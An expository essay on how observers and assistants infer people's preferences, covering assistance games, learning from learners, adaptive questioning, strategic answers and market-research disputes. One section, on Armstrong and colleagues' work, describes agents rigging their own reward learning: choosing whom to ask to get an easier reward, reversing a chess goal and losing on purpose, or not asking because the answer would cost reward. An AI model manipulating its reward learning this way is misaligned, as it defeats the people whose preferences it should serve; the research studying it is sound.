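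The error comes from double counting. The observer starts at 0.7 because it knows what typical users want, and the assistant books the cheap option for the same reason. Each time the observer updates on a booking, it counts that fact about typical users again as if it were new evidence about this user.

A person's own past choices are good evidence of their preferences. Ellis and Huang had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent. An agent that saw a person's choices predicted 74 percent of that person's later choices, against 71 percent for an agent that saw the instructions, and seeing two choices was enough to match the instructions. But if an earlier assistant made a user's bookings, the booking history contains only that assistant's prior and whatever the user told it. A developer could easily overlook this and have a new assistant learn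 from the history as if the user had made the bookings.

### When the act is new evidence

The proof fails if the assistant has information about the principal that isn't in the record, such as notes from earlier conversations or her emails. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, point out that chatbot providers have begun to save user data and connect to outside sources, so this exception is probably common.

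Suppose the assistant has private notes that are right about a user 80 percent of the time, and it follows them. One cheap booking then raises an observer's probability that the user prefers cheap options from 0.70 to 0.90. Another 99 cheap bookings based on the same notes add nothing, because the observer has already learned what the notes contain. The assistant's prior can also be private knowledge. If its developer has good data on what typical users want and the observer has no idea, the observer can learn something from the first booking but nothing from the next 99.

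Private knowledge of ordinary facts can matter too. Suppose the traveller tells her assistant "refundable", and the observer doesn't know whether she is cautious or her meeting is likely to fall through. The assistant sees in her calendar that the meeting is tentative, so it also books a cancellable hotel room. This booking suggests to the observer that the meeting is uncertain, which would explain her answer, so the observer should now think her less cautious.

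The second exception is anything the principal does after the act. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an assistant helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. In one case it builds the walls too tall, the person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removes the rest. Breaking the block is evidence about what the person wants, unlike the tall walls, which were only the assistant's guess.

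An assistant can treat a user's silence as evidence of approval. Suppose a user who gets the wrong option complains 30 percent of the time, independently on each trip, and one who gets the right option never complains. After ten cheap bookings without a complaint, the probability that the user wants the cheap option is 0.99. This inference assumes that a dissatisfied user would eventually complain. If half of the users who want the expensive option never check what the assistant booked, the probability can't rise above 0.82, however many bookings pass without a complaint.

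### Assistance games

The assistance game is the standard model of an assistant that asks because it doesn't know what someone wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot that act in the same environment. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ and the human's preferences θ. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches what the human does.

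The robot therefore tries to satisfy the human's preferences without adopting them. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that sees someone wanting coffee in the morning should learn to make coffee for that person, not to want coffee itself.

The robot's strategy can depend on everything it has observed but not on θ, which is the assumption in the proof above. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that some optimal pair of strategies uses only the current state and the robot's belief about θ. An observer who sees such a robot act can therefore learn at most what the robot believed about θ.

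This robot asks a question whenever the answer is likely to improve the shared reward by more than asking reduces it, so nobody has to program it to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes that reduction explicit by defining the reward as the value of reaching the user's goal minus a penalty for reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong help.

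In the fare example, suppose the user loses L if she gets the wrong ticket and c if she has to answer a question. The assistant is wrong 30 percent of the time if it books without asking and 20 percent of the time if it asks and follows the answer, so it should ask when c is less than 0.1L. In arrangement A, the observer learned about the traveller's own losses when she phoned her client. But an observer who sees the assistant ask learns only that it thought a mistake would be more than ten times as bad for the user as a question. The assistant formed that view before she answered, so it isn't evidence about her in particular.

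A missing question is even harder to interpret. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, discourages clarifying questions because it rewards single responses that people rate highly. An assistant trained this way may book without asking even when it is very unsure.

A strong prior can also override what the person does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. For the shape the person wants, the only good next move is to put a block at the side. For the other shape, a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. The person is therefore twice as likely to put a block at the side if they want the first shape. When they do, a robot using ordinary IRL updates its belief in that shape from b to 2b/(1 + b).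 If b starts at 0.3, it rises only to 0.46, and the robot completes the wrong shape. The robot completes the wrong shape whenever b starts below one third, whatever the person does, even if it assumes that the person never makes a mistake.

An observer who looks at the finished shape will then learn only the robot's prior. If the robot asked the person which shape to build, and answers were right 80 percent of the time, an answer naming the first shape would raise b from 0.3 to 0.63, and the robot would build what the person wanted. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead propose a robot that assumes people choose their moves partly to inform it.

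The model makes two assumptions that often don't hold for real assistants. One is that the human and the robot both see the full state of the world, so neither has private facts like those in the traveller's calendar. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) drops this assumption.

The other assumption is that people know their own preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, which Lawrence Chan worked on, studies a version in which people discover what they like only by trying it, as with durian or coriander. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan explains that this makes the robot's problem much harder, because it has to track what the person might currently believe about their own tastes. He also thinks assistance games saw little use because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings.

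AssistanceZero is some evidence against that last point. Its assistant dealt with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, and with a simulated human it built 27 percent of the goal and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. But assistants trained with PPO, a more standard method, built only 0 to 7 percent of the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues believe that these assistants learned early in training that placing or breaking a block was usually a mistake, so they did very little. An observer who inferred the humans' preferences from this inactivity would conclude that the humans didn't want a house.

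### Learning from someone who is still learning

An assistant that keeps learning might eventually act on the user's true preferences, and its actions would then be good evidence of them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a closely related problem in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. A learner repeatedly chooses actions and sees the reward of each. A predictor sees the actions but not the rewards, and tries to infer the reward function. In their example, the user of a recommendation system tries several film genres before finding out that she likes thrillers most.

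They consider two models of the learner. A *no-regret learner* may start badly, but its average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. If R* is the true reward function, a* the best action and aₜ the action at step t, then after T steps

T × R*(a*) − Σ R*(aₜ) ≤ f(T)

where f(T) grows more slowly than T.

A *Boltzmann learner* chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βR̂ₜ(a)), where R̂ₜ is its current estimate of the reward. The estimate must converge to the true reward fast enough that its total error over T steps grows more slowly than T. This learner never stops making mistakes, because β stays fixed.

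Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the predictor's error in three ways. The first, best-response error, is the reward someone would lose by taking the action with the highest predicted reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the Boltzmann choice distributions implied by the predicted and true rewards. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The third is the largest error in the predicted reward of any action. In the table, "possible" means that the predictor's average error goes to zero over time.

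| Error | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| KL divergence | Proved impossible in general | Conjectured |
| Largest error in any reward | Proved impossible in general | Proved possible |

For a no-regret learner, a very simple method finds the best action. The predictor assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to all others. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the predictor's total best-response error is at most 1 + f(T), because it repeats the learner's mistakes one step later. With several states, the predictor stores the learner's last action in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

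The impossibility proof uses a learner that always chooses hotel A over hotels B and C. This learner has no regret if A is worth 1 and the others nothing, or if all three are worth the same. Its behaviour is identical in both cases, so the predictor must be far from the truth in at least one of them, however long it observes the learner.

A Boltzmann learner reveals more because it sometimes chooses the worse options. The predictor counts how often the learner chooses each action, takes logarithms and divides by β. If the learner chooses A, B and C 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time and β = 1, then A is worth 0.69 more than B, and B is worth 1.10 more than C. Early choices, made when the learner knew little, distort these figures, but the distortion fades as the learner makes more choices. If the learner chose at random for its first 100 choices and settled into these frequencies for the next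 900, the predictor would estimate that A is worth 0.64 more than B instead of 0.69.

The guarantee applies only after the learner has tried every action at least once, and it is weak when some action is very rare. With several states, errors in rarely visited states also count for less. The predictor has to know β. It also has to fix the sum of the rewards in advance, because a constant added to every reward can't be inferred from behaviour.

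The two conjectures are less open than the table suggests. If every predicted reward is within e of the truth, the action that looks best is at most 2e worse than the best action, and the KL divergence is at most 2βe. In problems with one state, the proven result therefore implies that both of the other errors shrink once the learner has tried every action. This calculation isn't in the paper. The conjectures are stronger, because they require some method to keep the total error from the first step onward within a constant times β√(nT) for n actions.

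### What carries over to an assistant that learns by asking

The proof for the Boltzmann learner relies only on the learner's estimate converging to the truth, so it also applies to an assistant that learns from answers if its estimate also converges. Suppose the assistant asks the person before every trip, and each answer is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. If it follows the majority of the answers, its chance of being wrong falls from 20 percent after one answer to about 1 percent after 11. An observer who never sees the conversation could then infer the person's preferences from the assistant's bookings.

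The impossibility result carries over as well. An assistant that always books the traveller's favourite hotel reveals nothing about how she ranks the others.

The reason to expect convergence doesn't carry over. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' learner sees the true reward of everything it does. A traveller who stays in a noisy hotel will find out whether she minds the noise, but her assistant finds out only if she tells it. In the earlier example, the assistant asked 1,000 users one question each and then stopped. For 200 of them it keeps booking the wrong option, and its total regret grows with every trip. It fits neither model of the learner, although its behaviour stays the same, as if it had finished learning. Even an assistant that never stops asking may not converge if the user misunderstands the question in the same way each time.

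Some assistants do receive something like a reward, such as a rating after each trip. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses repeated games in which the assistant sees the human's action and the reward that follows, but never the preference itself. It gives efficient learning methods for the human and the assistant that eventually earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. This is a worst-case result, and many real tasks are surely easier, but an observer still can't assume that an assistant serves its user almost perfectly just because it has had plenty of feedback. Ratings that the observer doesn't see are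 also private knowledge, so the assistant's later acts can reveal something that the conversation doesn't.

### Users with unusual preferences

An observer mostly misreads users whose tastes differ from the assistant's prior. Park and colleagues examine how far questions can correct this. In their model, a task has n features, and the user prefers one of two options for each, such as a museum or a café for each stop on a holiday itinerary. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite typical tastes, and each user differs from their group's taste on any feature with probability p. The assistant knows how common each group is, but not which one the user belongs to. It asks about k features, gets correct answers and guesses the rest.

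Answering a question costs the user as much as getting one more feature right is worth, so the benefit to the user is simply the number of features that the assistant guesses correctly without asking. Suppose there are 40 features, 10 percent of users belong to the minority group and p is 0.1. These figures follow from the model:

| Questions | Average user | Majority user | Minority user |
|---|---|---|---|
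| 0 | 32.8 | 36.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 33.9 | 28.4 |

When the assistant asks two questions, majority users lose about two features and minority users gain 24. Asking one question would be worse than asking none, because a single minority answer raises the probability that the user is in the minority only from 10 to 50 percent, which isn't enough to change the assistant's guesses. A second minority answer raises it to 90 percent.

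With fewer features, an assistant that maximises the average benefit may not ask at all. If there are 6 features, p is 0 and 10 percent of users are in the minority, an assistant that asks nothing gets everything right for the majority and everything wrong for the minority, so the average benefit is 5.4. Asking one question would give every user a benefit of 5. Park and colleagues find that for small tasks like this, with a minority of that size, asking nothing is best on average at every value of p.

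An observer who infers preferences from the finished itineraries inherits these errors. With 40 features and no questions, every user gets the same itinerary, so the observer sees no sign of the minority. With two questions, 9 percent of users get a minority itinerary, which is close to the true 10 percent. Even then, each user expressed a preference about only 2 of the 40 features. The assistant guessed the other 38, and an observer who counts those guesses as the user's choices will greatly overestimate how much it knows about the user.

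The best number of questions depends on how much weight unusual users get. Park and colleagues tested this with data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They treated each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked, and assumed that each question took away 0.3 of the benefit of a correct guess. Four questions gave the highest average benefit. With a stronger aversion to inequality, nine were best, and with a stronger one still, asking about all ten was best. In their theoretical model, however, the best number can rise and then fall back to zero as aversion to inequality increases, partly because each question takes away more of the benefit, and a user who has to answer everything gains nothing overall.

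Park and colleagues' model requires the assistant to know the true distribution of preferences, and they acknowledge that it may not. Suppose the assistant with 40 features believes that only 1 percent of users are in the minority, when the true figure is 10 percent. It calculates that no number of questions is worth asking, so it asks none and gives every user the majority itinerary. A developer who then checks its belief against the itineraries will find no minority users.

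## Data produced by the learner's own questions

When the learner asks the questions itself, it can collect the evidence it lacks. But the data then depend on what the learner already believed, and people may behave differently when they know it is learning from them.

### What chosen tasks can settle

Suppose a refundable fare always costs $80 more than a nonrefundable one, and a traveller always buys it on trips that she considers equally risky. The airline can infer that the refund is worth at least $80 to her on those trips, but more purchases at the same prices won't narrow that estimate. It can learn much more by varying the price difference. If it knows that the refund is worth between $0 and $160 to her, it can start at $80, then try $120 if she buys the refundable fare or $40 if she doesn't, and keep halving the range, which is $1.25 wide after seven offers.

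Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward function. Representational unidentifiability covers differences, such as a change of scale, that never affect behaviour, so no experiment can detect them. Experimental unidentifiability, the harmful kind, arises when the observer hasn't yet seen the person in a situation where two different preferences would lead to different behaviour.

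Amin and Singh prove that an observer that can freely choose where each action leads can remove all experimental unidentifiability with a small, logarithmic number of experiments. This also removes the ambiguity from potential shaping, much as Cao and colleagues' second environment did. The one exception is a person who is indifferent between all states, who might act just as someone with strong preferences would.

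Real observers can rarely change the environment however they like. A psychologist can rearrange the walls of a mouse's maze but can't make the mouse fly. Amin and Singh show that when an observer has a fixed list of possible environments, greedily picking the most informative one at each step comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible choice.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) describe a simple procedure in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person has a fixed reward function θ, and the observer can add a known task reward R to it. One reference state has a reward of zero. In every other state s, the person can either stay forever or move permanently to the reference state. If she stays, θ(s) + R(s) is at least zero, and if she leaves, it is at most zero. The observer then adjusts R(s) and asks for another demonstration, halving the range of possible values for θ(s) each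 time. Because the size of the task reward is known, the observer can use it as a unit for measuring θ.

Each demonstration shows what the person does in every state, so all the searches run at the same time. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine every reward to within 0.01, whether there are 10 states or 10,000.

The observer does much worse if someone else chooses the tasks. It may never identify the rewards, because the same task might come up every day. Amin and colleagues instead limit the number of times the observer acts badly enough for the person to step in and demonstrate. With 10 states and a tolerance of 0.01, their upper bound is about 1,280 such mistakes. Some of this disadvantage is unavoidable, because they prove that when an opponent chooses the tasks, the number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to the number of unknown rewards.

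Choosing the cases also helps with Laidlaw and Russell's doctor. An observer who chose them would need four of her decisions, instead of 74, to estimate her threshold to within 0.05.

These figures assume that people never make mistakes. If each of the traveller's seven answers has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven are right is only 48 percent. An early mistake is the most damaging. If the refund is worth $100 to her but she accidentally declines it at $80, the search never tries a price above $80 again. She would then accept every later offer, which gives the observer a good reason to repeat the first one.

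### Biased users who look unbiased

Sometimes the observer has to change what a person experiences as well as which options she faces. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options, such as hotels, and learns from each stay. The user chooses by Thompson sampling, which means that before each choice she draws a random guess about each option from her current beliefs and takes the option with the best guess. The observer sees her choices but not how the stays went.

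Suppose hotel A is good on 50 percent of stays and hotel B on 80 percent. A biased user perceives 90 percent of good stays as good, but also 20 percent of bad ones. To her, A seems good 55 percent of the time and B 76 percent. An unbiased user whose hotels really are good 55 and 76 percent of the time would experience good and bad stays at the same rates, so if both users start with the same beliefs, their bookings follow exactly the same probability distribution. Biechy and colleagues prove this for any number of choices. In their simulations, standard classifiers given up to 800 choices per user identified the biased users no better than chance.

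The proof depends on the observer not knowing how good the hotels are. If the observer knew that B was good on 80 percent of stays, it could in principle detect that the user was acting as if the figure were 76 percent.

Confirmation bias is different, because what the user perceives depends on what she already believes. In the version Biechy and colleagues study, she always notices a good stay, but the more highly she thinks of a hotel, the less likely she is to notice a bad stay there. She may then keep choosing an inferior hotel forever. Whether an observer can detect this bias from choices alone is still an open question.

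An observer that can intervene can test for this bias by making one option fail several times in a row and seeing whether the user returns to it. In one simulation, each user starts out believing that an option succeeds 83 percent of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user lowers that estimate to 23 percent, below both alternatives, while a biased user who interprets every failure as a success raises it to 95 percent. The test separated the two groups almost completely in 16 rounds (total variation distance of 0.9). When the observer could cause a failure only if the user had chosen the option anyway, separation took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced fewer failures, 9.6 on average instead of 16.1.

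The simulated bias was extreme, with a biased user at the starting belief noticing about one failure in 3,600. Biechy and colleagues found that the test still worked for considerably weaker biases, but for the weakest it didn't separate the groups within 600 rounds. The test can also fail completely for the fixed kind of misperception. A user who overlooks some good stays but always notices bad ones sees a forced failure exactly as an unbiased user does, so the test can't tell them apart.

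Nobody should run this test on real customers, who would leave long before the sixteenth bad hotel. Biechy and colleagues say so too, and they want to prohibit fabricated outcomes altogether. A loyal guest may also know something the observer doesn't, for example that the hotel is noisy only during building work.

### When the choice of question drops out

An observer that chooses each question based on earlier answers produces an uneven record. It may have asked the traveller about refunds nine times and about breakfast once. Whether it must correct for this imbalance depends on how it chose the questions.

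Let θ be the person's preferences, qₜ the question at step t, yₜ the answer, and hₜ the record of all earlier questions and answers. The probability of the whole record is then

P(q₁, y₁, …, q_T, y_T | θ) = Π P(qₜ | hₜ, θ) P(yₜ | qₜ, hₜ, θ)

where the product runs over all T steps. Now suppose that the observer chose each question using only the recorded history, perhaps with some randomness. Then P(qₜ | hₜ, θ) = P(qₜ | hₜ), which is the same number for every θ. When we apply Bayes' rule, these factors appear in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so they cancel:

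P(θ | record) = P(θ) Π P(yₜ | qₜ, hₜ, θ) / Σ P(θ′) Π P(yₜ | qₜ, hₜ, θ′)

The observer can model the answers and ignore how it chose the questions. Its choice of questions cancels out of the inference, for the same reason that an assistant's act is uninformative once the conversation is known. The decision to stop asking also cancels out, as long as it depends only on the record.

The condition fails if the choice of question depends on something about the person that isn't in the record. Suppose half of all travellers are cautious. A travel agent can often recognize them by voice, and asks 80 percent of them about insurance but only 20 percent of the others. A traveller who is asked about insurance therefore has an 80 percent chance of being cautious, up from 50, even before she answers. An observer that ignores the choice of question loses this evidence. If it estimates the share of all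 travellers who are cautious from those asked about insurance, it will get 80 percent instead of 50.

Deleting data can cause the same problem. A company might use last year's answers to decide what to ask this year, then delete those answers and analyse only the new ones. This year's questions then depend on θ through answers that the observer no longer has.

### Why simple averages can mislead

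Ignorability applies to the likelihood, and an observer that calculates something else may still go wrong. Suppose it asks each person once whether they would pay for a refundable fare on a given trip, and asks about a second trip only if they say yes. Everyone says yes with probability 0.5, independently each time. Out of 1,000 people, we expect the following:

| Answers | People | Share of yes answers per person |
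|---|---|---|
| No | 500 | 0 |
| Yes, then no | 250 | 0.5 |
| Yes, then yes | 250 | 1 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the number of people, is 0.375. Pooling all the answers gives the correct 0.5, since the 1,000 people gave 750 yes answers to 1,500 questions. The weighted average is too low because a person who first answers no is not asked again, and that single no counts as much as two answers from someone else. Pooling works because it maximises the likelihood, in which each answer counts once.

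Pooling is only correct if everyone has the same probability of saying yes. If half of the people say yes 20 percent of the time and half 80 percent, the true average is still 0.5, but pooling gives 0.56 because people who tend to say yes answer more questions. The observer needs a likelihood that lets this probability vary between people. They can then estimate the average of 0.5 from the first answers and the amount of variation from the second answers. Among those who said yes once, 68 percent say yes again, compared with 50 percent if everyone were alike.

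### A dispute in market research

Market researchers had this argument about conjoint analysis, which estimates how much customers value each feature of a product from their ratings of, or choices between, whole products. Some versions use earlier answers to choose each question, looking for pairs of products the customer seems to value about equally. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, argue that this practice biases the estimates, making less valuable features look too valuable relative to the others.

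Their technical appendix, *Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis, Appendix* (2004), proves it for two features. Suppose breakfast is worth $20 to a customer and a quiet room $30. The first question asks how much more one is worth than the other, and the second asks what one of them is worth alone. To keep the second question balanced, the researcher asks about whichever feature the first answer suggests is worth less, then uses that answer to work out the value of the other.

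Suppose the first answer is wrong by $20, with equal probability in either direction, and the second is right. If the error favours breakfast, breakfast seems to be worth $10 more than quiet. The researcher asks about quiet, hears $30 and concludes that breakfast is worth $40. If the error favours quiet, quiet seems to be worth $30 more than breakfast. The researcher asks about breakfast, hears $20 and concludes that quiet is worth $50. On average, breakfast comes out at $30 and quiet at $40. Both are $10 too high, and breakfast seems to be worth three quarters as much as quiet instead of two thirds. The error doesn't average out because the researcher only checks the feature that the error made look worse.

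Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, reply with the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood function contains all the information in the data about the unknown quantities. Bayesian analysis follows this principle automatically. Once the researcher has the data, any analysis that follows it can ignore how earlier answers shaped later questions.

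Both sides are right, but about different calculations. Suppose 1,000 customers share the tastes in the example. If the researcher estimates each customer's values separately and averages the results, the averages will be $30 and $40, however many customers there are. Pulling each estimate towards the average won't help, because the average is wrong. But if the researcher fits one model to all the answers, the errors in answers to the first question cancel out and the model recovers the true values. On average, customers say that quiet is worth $10 more than breakfast, those asked about breakfast say $20, and those asked about quiet say $30.

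With only one customer and two answers, maximizing the likelihood gives the same values that Hauser and Toubia criticise. A Bayesian can do better only with a reasonable prior, which would assign a low probability to her valuing a quiet room at $50 if few customers do. Ignorability therefore lets the researcher leave the choice of questions out of the calculation, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular estimate will be right on average.

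### Questions that change the answers

The remaining factor in the likelihood, P(yₜ | qₜ, hₜ, θ), has to describe how people actually answer the questions they get. Reweighting the questions can't correct an error in this factor. Adaptive questions may concentrate on the cases that the model gets wrong, which is one reason researchers test these methods in simulations.

A question can change what people think about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, teach a robot arm to carry things such as a cup of coffee. A person who demonstrates the task may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot works out which aspects the person neglected, asks them to choose between two movements that differ in those aspects, and tells them what to focus on. In a user study, choosing questions this way and telling people what to focus on both helped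 the robot learn the right reward.

Their model of the answers depends on the robot's explanation. Each feature has its own β, which is zero for features the robot didn't mention. Suppose an assistant shows the traveller two hotels and says "please focus on noise", and she picks the quiet one, which costs $60 more. If the observer assumes that she also considered the price, it will infer that quiet is worth at least $60 to her. But if she considered only noise, as asked, her answer shows only that she prefers quiet.

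A leading question can bias an observer's estimate if the observer ignores how the wording affects the answers. Suppose half of all travellers want a refundable fare, and an assistant asks, "You'd like to be able to get your money back, wouldn't you?" Ninety percent of those who want the fare say yes, but so do 60 percent of those who don't. If the observer knows these rates, a yes raises the probability that a traveller wants the fare to 60 percent and a no lowers it to 20 percent. Three quarters of travellers say yes, so the average estimate stays at 50 percent, as it should. If the observer instead treats every answer as 80 percent reliable, the average estimate rises to 65 percent. An airline that earned more from refundable fares could then inflate the estimated demand for them just by asking in this way.

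### Learning that depends on what the learner does

That airline is an example of influenceable learning, where the conclusion depends on the learner's actions as well as on facts fixed beforehand. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function while trying to earn that reward. Such an agent may prefer to learn a reward that is easy to earn.

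They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h. The process is *uninfluenceable* if some fixed rule says how likely each reward function is in each possible environment μ, and the agent only finds out which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if no action can change the average reward function the agent expects to learn, and *riggable* otherwise. This property is weaker than being uninfluenceable, so every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A Bayesian observer with a correct model of the answers and a fixed θ is uninfluenceable, which is why the leading question did no harm when the observer knew the true rates.

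The main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, asks one parent which to become, and accepts the answer. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and being a doctor earns 1 if medicine is. The same learning rule can have any of the three properties, depending on what the child expects the parents to say.

| What the child expects | What the choice of parent changes | Type of process |
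|---|---|---|
| Both will say "banker" or both "doctor", with equal probability | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | The career, whenever the parents disagree, but not the average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The career, with certainty | Riggable |

In the last case the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and learns nothing. Suppose that asking the mother also lowers the reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father, even though asking her is worse by both standards. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions would likewise make the agent accept a result that is certainly worse by all of them.

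Being unriggable isn't enough to prevent manipulation. In another example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent should try to win with that colour. Before the flip, the agent can reverse its goal, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose win is rewarded, so the average hasn't changed. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal and then loses on purpose.

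Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid, with money one step north of the start, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When the agent knew that the mother would say "banker", it still walked to her and back before taking the money, earning 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have earned by going straight to the money. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it asked neither. Until it asked, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right, so it went straight to the money, expecting a reward of 4.9. Judged by the answer both parents would have given, it earned −0.1.

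This last agent is a concern for inferring preferences from questions. In arrangement A, not asking suggested that the stakes were low or that the agent was already confident. This agent is confident of the answer but doesn't ask because the answer would oblige it to do something less rewarding.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to make the agent pursue the reward it *would have* learned if it had followed some fixed default policy. In their analogy, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. Doing so gains it nothing if it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, because its own note isn't evidence of what that person would have written. For a travel assistant, the rule might be to book whatever the traveller would have asked for in reply to one neutral question.

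On the grid, the default policy was to go straight to the mother, and the counterfactual agent using that policy avoided both of the failures above. When the parents' answers were independent, it earned 5.0 by the mother's standard, while the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer and earned 2.45 on average. The mother's answer was the correct standard only because the default policy went to her. If it had gone to the father, the ordinary agent would have done nothing wrong. Someone therefore still has to decide whose answer counts, and to which question. Much of this has to be settled before the learning starts because, as Armstrong and colleagues add, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

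The remedy also assumes that people have a preference before they are asked. Some people form one only while answering, in which case the answer they would have given to a different question may be just as much theirs.

### People who teach

Someone who knows that an observer is learning from her may try to help by choosing actions partly for what they will convey. The Boltzmann model then no longer describes her choices.

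Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model this in three steps. A person who is simply doing a task follows the Boltzmann model, which gives each course of action j a probability P_doing(j | R) under the reward function R. An observer who assumes this uses Bayes' rule to calculate P_observing(R | j). A person who is showing the task chooses whatever would lead such an observer to the right answer:

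P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α

The sum runs over all courses of action j′, and a higher α means that she concentrates more on the most informative ones.

Suppose the traveller cares mostly about quiet, and the observer thinks she is equally likely to care mostly about price. She can book a quiet cheap hotel or a quiet expensive one. When nobody is learning from her, she books the cheap one 60 percent of the time. A traveller who cares mostly about price would book it 95 percent of the time. The observer would put the probability that she cares mostly about quiet at 39 percent after seeing her book the cheap hotel, and at 89 percent after seeing her book the expensive one. With α = 1, she therefore books the expensive hotel 70 percent of the time when she is teaching, up from 40 percent.

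The observer would be right to conclude that she cares about quiet. But if it fits a Boltzmann model to her bookings without knowing that she is teaching, it will also conclude that she likes spending money, since she chooses the expensive hotel more often than the cheap one.

Ho and colleagues tested the model in two experiments with 60 people each, leaving out a few with missing data. In the first, people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Those whose bonus depended on a partner learning the goal from them chose a path that made the goal clear early in 1.82 out of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task. In the second, people crossed a grid where some tile colours were safe and others lost them points. Those showing a partner which tiles were safe did so by looping over them, and returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared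 with 0.10 for those only doing the task.

A standard IRL algorithm, which assumed that everyone was only doing the task, learned the true rewards better from the people who were demonstrating it. This suggests that teaching helps even an observer that doesn't recognise it. However, Ho and colleagues didn't allow the algorithm to give any coloured tile a positive reward. Without that limit, it might have inferred that people who walked in circles on the orange tiles enjoyed them, the same mistake as inferring that the traveller likes spending money.

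An observer can instead model the person as teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do this for the robot that builds shapes out of blocks. They start with a person who acts as if alone and a robot that assumes she does. They then model a person who anticipates how this robot will respond, and finally a robot that interprets actions as coming from such a person. For the second shape, a block at the side and a block on top were equally good moves, but a person who considers the robot will choose the top, because a block at the side might suggest the first shape. The final robot can therefore take a block at the side as a clear sign that she wants the first shape, whatever it believed before.

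She may not be teaching, however. If she wants the second shape and isn't thinking about the robot, she will put the block at the side half the time, and the robot will then build the wrong shape. A robot that started out 70 percent sure of the second shape and assumed no teaching would have built the right one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this problem, but reply that a robot that expects teaching is at least more responsive to what people do, which makes it easier to steer. That is a good reason to build an assistant this way, but a weaker one for an observer who wants to infer preferences accurately. Such an observer could instead assign a probability to whether the person is teaching.

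### People who answer strategically

People who know that an observer is learning from them may also want to mislead it. If an airline uses a traveller's answers to set her fares, she has a reason to say she would never pay extra for a refundable ticket.

*Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) studies this problem in economic experiments, where people usually know the rules and are paid according to their answers. To measure someone's attitude to risk, an experimenter offers a choice between a lottery and a sure amount, and raises the amount until the person takes it. At the end, the experimenter picks one of the questions at random and gives the person what they chose.

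Suppose the lottery pays $100 or nothing on the flip of a coin, the offers rise in steps of $10, and the traveller cares only about her average winnings. The lottery is then worth $50 to her. If she honestly stops at $50, she gets something worth $50 whichever question comes up. If she holds out for $60, she has a one in six chance of getting $60 and otherwise plays the lottery, so she averages $51.67. Holding out for $100 is best, with an average of $55. With the utility function Echenique and Prasad use as an example, a more cautious person who values the lottery at about $31 would also do best to hold out for $100, so the experimenter couldn't tell the two apart.

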